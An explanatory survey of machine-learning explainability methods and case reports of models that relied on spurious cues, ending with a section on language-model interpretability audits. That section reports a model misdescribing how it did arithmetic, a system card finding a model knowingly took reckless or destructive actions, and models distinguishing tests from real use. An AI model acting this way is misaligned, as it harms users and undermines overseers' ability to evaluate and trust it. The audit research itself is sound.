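Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features of an input, such as an applicant's income and age, and the winnings are the change in the model's output. The idea is to add the features one at a time, record how much each changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order. For a set *F* of features,

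*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*.

A model with two features, A and B, might output 0.30 with neither, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.85 with both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
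| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 |
| B, then A | 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.225 |

The two values add up to 0.55, which is the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.85. Alone, A would have added 0.20 and B 0.10. The remaining 0.25 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley calculation splits it evenly between them. The explanation doesn't show that split, so a model without interaction, where A always adds 0.325 and B always adds 0.225, would get the same explanation.

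Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. These requirements are sensible, but a user may care about other properties.

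The exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features, and 20 features have over a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, approximates it by fitting a linear model to a sample of combinations, much as LIME does but with different weights. Both methods remain common for data in tables.

Models usually can't accept an input with a missing feature, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other examples. The standard shortcut treats the features as independent, so it can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The explanation then depends partly on the model's outputs for these inputs.

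Integrated Gradients has a similar problem. It starts from a baseline *b*, often a black image, and adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from there to the actual input:

*R*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. But with a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get a score of zero even if the network recognises a black horse by its colour.

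### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, such as the $200 of extra income that would have secured a loan, contain no scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the input *x*′ to minimise

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *y*′ is the desired output and *d* is the distance from the real input. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′. Any algorithm that can train the network can usually do this search.

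The distance *d* must be chosen carefully. The paper's example is a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race. With an ordinary squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The paper's preferred distance divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation). A search using this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which gives readable results such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

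For two Black students, the search also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network used race. For the white students, it changed only the exam score, even though the network was the same. An applicant whose counterfactual doesn't mention race therefore can't conclude that race had no effect on the decision.

Explaining a network's decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would alter it is harder with images. That change is often a pattern too faint for people to see, so it is of little use as an explanation.

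### Features inside the network

All the methods so far give reasons in terms of the input. Other methods look for concepts in the network's activations. A linear probe is the simplest. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records the list of activations *a* that each picture produces at one layer, and fits

*p*(stripes) = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *σ* here is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer contains information about stripes. That is cheap to find out, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, the researcher can push the activations in the direction *w* and see whether the output changes. A probe also finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, which is the same weakness as a test for a suspected cue.

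Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts. They address the problem that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. The autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the activations *a* as a longer list *h* and then tries to rebuild them:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑᵀ(*a* − *b*₁) + *b*₂)

*â* = *W*₁ᵀ*h* + *b*₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction of *a* and the second penalises many or large entries in *h*. As a result, only a few entries of *h* are active for any one input, and researchers hope that each corresponds to one recognisable concept. To name an entry, they look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to do so.

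*Discover-then-Name* (2024) notes that sparsity doesn't guarantee that the entries match human concepts. Each name is also a guess, based on a few examples, about what the entry responds to. The reconstruction always loses some information.

### A language model's own reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. The explanation is fluent and can mention considerations that a heat map cannot show. But the model produces it the same way as any other text, by repeatedly calculating a likely next word. It has no separate log of its calculations to copy from.

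A model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if the model writes them before the answer, because it then processes them as input when it continues. Even then, they may omit a cue that influenced both the reasoning and the answer. Experiments with planted cues can measure how often this happens.

A language model can also rewrite an attribution as prose, as in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. The content of the explanation then comes from a calculation on the model that made the decision. The prose can't be more faithful to the model than that calculation is, and the rewriting may introduce new mistakes.

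### Why methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of one decision, even when all of them work as designed. The two-feature model shows why:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove one feature from the full input) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Add one feature to the empty input | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| LIME, if each removed feature halves a copy's weight | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.633 |

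All four rows are correct. They differ because each measures something different about the same four outputs, and A and B interact. If the features' effects simply added up, the rows would be identical. Here every method ranks A above B, but with thousands of interacting pixels the rankings can differ too. The choice of baseline adds further disagreement. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns a disagreement of this kind between LRP and removing each part of the input in turn.

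Someone who sees only one heat map can't tell how much of it is due to the method. Running several methods helps a little, but their agreement doesn't prove the explanation is right, because methods that share a baseline can share its faults.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with the correct one, because nobody knows it. Instead, they most often use a deletion test, also called pixel-flipping. They remove the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, then the next highest, and record the network's output after each step. If the network relied on those pixels, the output should fall quickly.

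Samek and colleagues used a deletion test to compare occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP. All three did much better than removing pixels in random order, and Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the network's output. But when the researchers removed the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest from a picture of a dog, the output collapsed although the dog still looked almost intact. The method had found pixels to which the network was oversensitive, and had missed much of the pattern that the network used to recognise the dog. A method can score well on a deletion test by finding either those pixels or the pattern.

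Deletion also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar. Samek and colleagues filled the gaps with plausible surroundings to reduce this effect. For sparse autoencoders, researchers replace the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much of the network's performance remains. This tests whether the entries preserve the information the network needs, but not whether researchers have named them correctly.

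Samek and colleagues also used the compressed file size of the heat maps to estimate how readable they were. Occlusion scored best, at about 700 bytes, compared with about 5,800 for Integrated Gradients. A blank heat map would score even better, so this measure is useful only alongside a measure of faithfulness.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can fail completely as a guide to how a model's output would change if an input changed. For example, if SHAP gives an applicant's income a positive value, a lender can't conclude from that alone that raising the income would raise the model's score.

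Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a set of baseline examples. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

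In a model whose only feature is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income gets +0.1, whether the score would rise, fall or stay flat as income increases from its present level. The attribution compares the applicant with other people, so it doesn't answer the lender's question about how a change to this applicant would affect the score.

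The general proof uses the same gap. Bilodeau and colleagues fix how a model behaves near the input, then bend it elsewhere, where the baseline examples lie, until the attribution takes any value they like. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and get the same attribution. If sensitivity is the share of cases in which a test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity the share in which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, then in the worst case

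specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin.

A feature can have an attribution score of zero even when the model uses it, which matters when looking for shortcuts. In a two-feature model, for example, a feature that adds 0.2 to the output on its own and subtracts 0.2 when the other is present has a Shapley value of zero.

To see whether attributions also fail outside the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is limited evidence against heat maps,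 because the experiment changed only single pixels, while a developer looking at a heat map wants to know about a region, such as the corner with the tag.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and for a sufficiently small change the plain slope gives the right answer. The theorem also doesn't undermine attributions as explanations of how this output differs from the baseline, which is the question they address. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with correlated features, but shows that scoring groups of features together can avoid it.

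Nor does the theorem prove that a model's behaviour is unknowable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. If its output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random trials within a distance *δ* detect an effect of size *ε* with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5% change in one feature and an effect of 1%, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features at once, the estimate is about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. Once someone suspects a cue, testing it directly is therefore more reliable than using an attribution.

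### Using readable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions, developers should build a model people can read instead of trying to explain one they can't. She objects that an explanation can't be completely faithful, since it would then be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. A simple stand-in that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and users can't tell which explanations to trust.

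This is a good argument against stand-in models, but it is weaker against other explanations, which can be incomplete without being false. For example, the statement "Removing A lowers this output by 0.45" is exactly true even though it leaves out most of the model.

Rudin objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same for one picture of a dog. A developer who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring.

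She also denies that readable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
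- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

An algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of errors plus *λ* times the number of rules. With *λ* = 0.01, it includes an extra rule only if that rule improves accuracy by at least one percentage point.

The COMPAS example shows that courts may be using a more complex model than they need. It isn't evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her policy proposal, which applies more widely, would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well readable models perform. A bank could apply either rule to its loan model now.

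Critics reply that the condition often fails. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites the view that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. *No silver bullet* argues instead that even decision trees and rule lists need computed explanations, because the reasons a person reads off them can include many conditions that had no effect on the decision.

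Images and language are the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal, since a list of rules about individual pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some readability into such networks without losing accuracy. One way is to use a concept bottleneck. To identify a bird's species, for example, the network first predicts named concepts, such as "yellow legs", and then chooses a species using only those predictions. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall when the task depends on concepts missing from the network's list.

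In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano tried to reduce that risk by taking the concepts from the network itself. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on an already trained image network. A language model that can process pictures named each concept the autoencoder found and marked whether it was present in about 1,000 images. They then trained a new layer to recognise these concepts and a simple linear model to choose the answer from them. They limited the linear model so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class.

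| Task | Original network | New method | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in ImageNet, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than money. In MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis says that black-box models still outperform the team's. Losing three points of accuracy may be acceptable for identifying birds, but a hospital would have to think hard about losing nearly seven on skin lesions.

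In return, the hospital would get an explanation that it can test. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed a skin cancer because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis.

The concept names can still mislead. Numbers that supposedly represent a concept can carry other information about the answer, a problem called leakage. An earlier method matched the original bird network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision, even after De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage in their own method but doesn't eliminate it. Only the last step is readable, because a deep network still determines whether a picture contains yellow legs, and it could be using the branch the bird is sitting on.

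## Case reports of models that used the wrong evidence

None of these methods is guaranteed to describe a network correctly, but researchers have used several of them to find real faults. The best-known cases come from image recognition and medicine. Most of the models were used only in research, and three of the most famous were not deep networks, so the cases are weaker evidence about deep networks in products than they may seem.

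### A copyright tag on horse photos

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photos that researchers used for years to compare such models. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns in a photo and gives the summary to a linear model. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse photos above the rest, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the older model.

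Heat maps showed that the deep network relied on the horse and rider to reach its score, while the older model relied mostly on the bottom left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag there from one horse-themed website. The collection had been a standard test for nearly a decade, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

To check the heat maps, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photo, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model labelled the picture a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. Nobody repaired the older model, which existed only for research.

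The deep network in this case did not rely on the tag, but other deep networks can. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained one on five of the collection's categories, and its heat maps highlighted the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had suggested that their network avoided this shortcut because it was first trained on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied. Schramowski's network was also first trained on ImageNet, so that can't be the whole explanation.

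A test on horse photos from another source would probably have exposed the older model. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the long-unnoticed tags are clear evidence that you can't find such faults by watching what a model does. Their experiment with hurdles supports the argument better. They sorted the horse photos by whether they showed a jumping hurdle, and both models did better on the photos with hurdles. According to the heat maps, only the older model relied on the hurdles, but a tester who saw only the scores might conclude that both did. The deep network used the horse and the rider's knees, and it happened to do very well on horses facing the camera in mid-jump. Erasing the hurdles would also have settled the question, but it would have taken a lot of photo editing.

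### Searching a whole dataset

Looking through thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program sort them into groups. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Compute a heat map for every photo in a category, and shrink them all to the same size, such as a 20 × 20 grid.
2. Link each heat map to the few that are most similar to it. Set *W*ᵢⱼ = 1 if heat maps *i* and *j* have a link, and 0 otherwise.
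3. Form the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* lists on its diagonal how many links each heat map has. Compute the eigenvalues of *L*, which are numbers that summarise its structure. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.
4. Real groups usually overlap a little, so look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
5. Have a person look at some photos from each group and work out what they have in common.

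The program sorted the older model's horse photos into four groups. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles in another, and on the tag in the last two, one of upright photos and the other of wide photos.

Using the same procedure, the researchers then found a fault in the deep network. The network recognised aeroplanes well, with an average precision of 88.1%. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software filled the space above and below a wide photo by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a plane in flight, this usually produced smooth bands of blue, and the network had learned to treat such bands as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked at heat maps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this. When they filled the space in other ways, the network's output for "aeroplane" fell on average, and it fell furthest with random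 noise.

This case is good evidence that explanations can reveal when a deep network uses a cue nobody suspected. The fault was fairly minor because the network relied mainly on the planes, although the researchers warned that pointing a camera at the sky could cause false alarms. The procedure probably works best for cues that stay in one place, like a border or a corner tag, because it compares heat maps location by location. A cue that moved around the picture might not form a group.

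Someone also has to decide whether an unexpected strategy is a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. Heat maps of its decisions did not highlight the flippers. The network scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. This strategy works for getting a high score in that game, but a few strong shoves would end play on a real pinball machine.

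### Correcting a model through its explanations

Schramowski and colleagues repaired a network meant to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a serious disease of the crop. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. The network's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy over the two classes, was 99%, which seemed too good because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

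The leaf samples were small discs lying on agar, a nutrient gel. Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers then measured the light reflected by the gel and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. The network would have been useless to a farmer, because beet fields contain no agar.

A plant biologist looked at the heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. She marked the leaf in the images, and the researchers retrained the network to minimise

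error on the labels + *λ*₁ Σ (*A* · ∂log *ŷ*/∂*h*)² + *λ*₂ Σ *θ*²

Here *ŷ* is the network's output, *h* is an activation in its last convolutional layer, and *A* is 1 outside the leaf and 0 on it. The middle term therefore penalises the network when activity outside the leaf affects its output. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights *θ*.

The researchers had no images without the telltale gel, so they made some by replacing the background in their test images:

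| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The correction trains the network to produce a good heat map, and a network might learn to do that while still using the gel in some way the heat map doesn't show. The altered images test for this. The corrected network did much better on these images, where the gel was no help, so its behaviour had changed along with its heat map.

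A company that bought the model with the highest accuracy on the unaltered test would have chosen the one that used the gel. Test accuracy also favoured the uncorrected network in the horse tag case, where correction moved the network's heat maps off the tag but lowered its accuracy from 78% to 73%.

Correction didn't always work. A second beet network used ordinary colour photos, and Schramowski and colleagues could not make it ignore the background completely with any settings they tried. Their method is also easiest to apply when the cue and the object are in different places, because a biologist can then mark the leaf and exclude the gel. A colour cast that covers both can't be excluded this way.

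### The asthma rule

The most persuasive medical case involved a model that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, while logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted factors, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.

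The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that care.

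The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They decided not to use the networks on patients and used logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma. The networks were small by today's standards, so this isn't direct evidence about deep networks.

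Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more accurate kind of readable model:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The model has one curve *f*ⱼ for each feature of the patient, such as age, and a heat map *f*ᵢⱼ for each of a few pairs of features. It adds up the values that these curves and heat maps give for the patient, and a fixed function *g* relates the total to the probability of death. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could delete it or redraw it by hand.

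The new model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease, and says the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program that had revealed one of the network's other problems hadn't produced rules about these two conditions.

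Testing the model on data from other hospitals might never have exposed the asthma problem, because if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care, the pattern would hold and the model would score well. A direct test would have meant withholding care from people with asthma, which no hospital should do. This case therefore shows the value of an explanation better than the others. The rule accurately summarized the records, so the explanation was useful only because someone with medical knowledge read it. The team also doesn't seem to have checked its assumption about the networks, which it could have done by switching the asthma entry on and off and comparing the predicted risks.

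### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a fault that data from another hospital exposed. The team trained deep networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These were research networks that no hospital used. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

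The network had learned to tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the NIH ones, so the source of an X-ray was a very good clue. Imagine a rule that ignores the picture and rates every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. For a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without:

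- In about 73% of pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- In about 25%, both are from the same source. This is a tie, which counts as half.
- In about 2%, the rule ranks them the wrong way round.

The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for a rule like this. When they tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so telling the sources apart had contributed a lot to the score of 0.931.

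They confirmed this by varying how well the cue predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the joint test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the joint test but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

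Zech and colleagues later made heat maps for a separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. The network was over 99.9% accurate for the two main sources. The heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps could therefore have misled a developer into thinking that cropping out the tokens would solve the problem.

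Using images from a single hospital wouldn't necessarily help. Another network could tell with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, which had different rates of pneumonia. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images themselves.

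The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on only one of the two main sources did worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore one such cue, whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This network did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. The developers had to identify the cue before they could train the network to ignore it.

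### COVID-19 and skin cancer

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published deep networks that seemed to detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive examples were 408 X-rays from scientific articles and websites, and their negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The networks could use any consistent difference between the two collections as a cue, such as the style of the labels on the images. They did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

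Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, which was encouraging, but also the left-right markers, arrows, and edges of the image. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays to see whether the classifiers used them. The predictions shifted toward the class each marker came from. Since almost any edit might change the output a little, they also swapped random patches of the same size as a control. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, probably because patients were positioned differently in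 the two collections.

Some of these cues also appeared in the Spanish data. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays there too, so a network could use position and still do well on the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that hospitals shouldn't use such models without explanations. The first conclusion is plausible but imprecise, because they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on cues like position. The second is a reasonable warning about relying on one outside test. Even so, an outside test revealed the problem first, and swapping the markers proved that the networks used them.

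Another way to find such cues is to test the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to only one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative cases better than chance, the collection contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely accessible collection of COVID-19 X-rays, both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Researchers can run this test before training a diagnostic model, but it covers only the properties they thought to check.

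It is unclear how widely hospitals used the faulty COVID-19 models in patient care. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests.

In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers, some of them publicly available, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. A generative model changed each picture until the classifier's answer flipped, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers used the pigmentation of the mark, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo. Colour balance affects every pixel, so it would have been hard to show on a heat map. The dermatologists didn't have to suspect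 colour balance in advance, but they could only describe changes that the generative model made.

### A sepsis alarm that used antibiotic orders

Much simpler methods exposed a fault in a sepsis model used by hundreds of hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes electronic records for hospitals, released the model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a logistic regression, not a deep network. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

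One of the model's inputs was whether clinicians had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting something they had already worked out. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician intervened, which removed much of that advantage.

Antibiotics were probably not the only problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

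A buyer can find a fault like this without a heat map. If the seller shared the list of inputs, a buyer could have asked why it included antibiotic orders. Showing how badly the model performed still required outside data.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, based on decision trees, that hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems. The first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis lowered the second version's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. It still produced many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

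According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported a fault in it.

### Language models

A language model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is correct and its method is sound. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features that its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. A user who tried to check the model's method from its explanation would have checked one that it hadn't used.

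Anthropic has since used internal features in the system cards it publishes when it releases a model. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic analyzed the model's internals and concluded that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching it which actions are forbidden may not be enough, because it already has that information.

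These audits also look for signs that a model can recognise a test. Anthropic reported that the internal features of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for features in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that indicated unspoken awareness of a test, then suppressed them to see whether the model behaved differently. This resembles cutting the copyright tag out of a horse photo, and it provides better evidence than the features alone.

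So far, internal features seem to have informed fairly specific judgements. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was also auditing its own products, and outsiders usually can't repeat an analysis of internal features because they don't have access to the models' internals.

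### How the faults came to light

| Case | Deep network? | In real use? | First sign of the fault | How researchers changed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | No | No | Heat map | Removed and added the tag |
| Aeroplane borders (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Yes | No | Groups of heat maps | Filled the borders differently |
| Beet leaves (Schramowski and colleagues) | Yes | No | Suspiciously high score, then heat maps | Replaced the background |
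| Asthma (Caruana and colleagues) | No | No | Readable rule | No test reported |
| Hospital X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Yes | No | Outside data | Changed the pneumonia rates |
| COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not | Outside data | Swapped the markers |
| Skin cancer (DeGrave and colleagues, 2023) | Yes | Some publicly available | Generated counterfactual images | Generated altered images |
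| Sepsis (Epic's first version) | No | Yes | Outside data | Left out scores after clinicians intervened |

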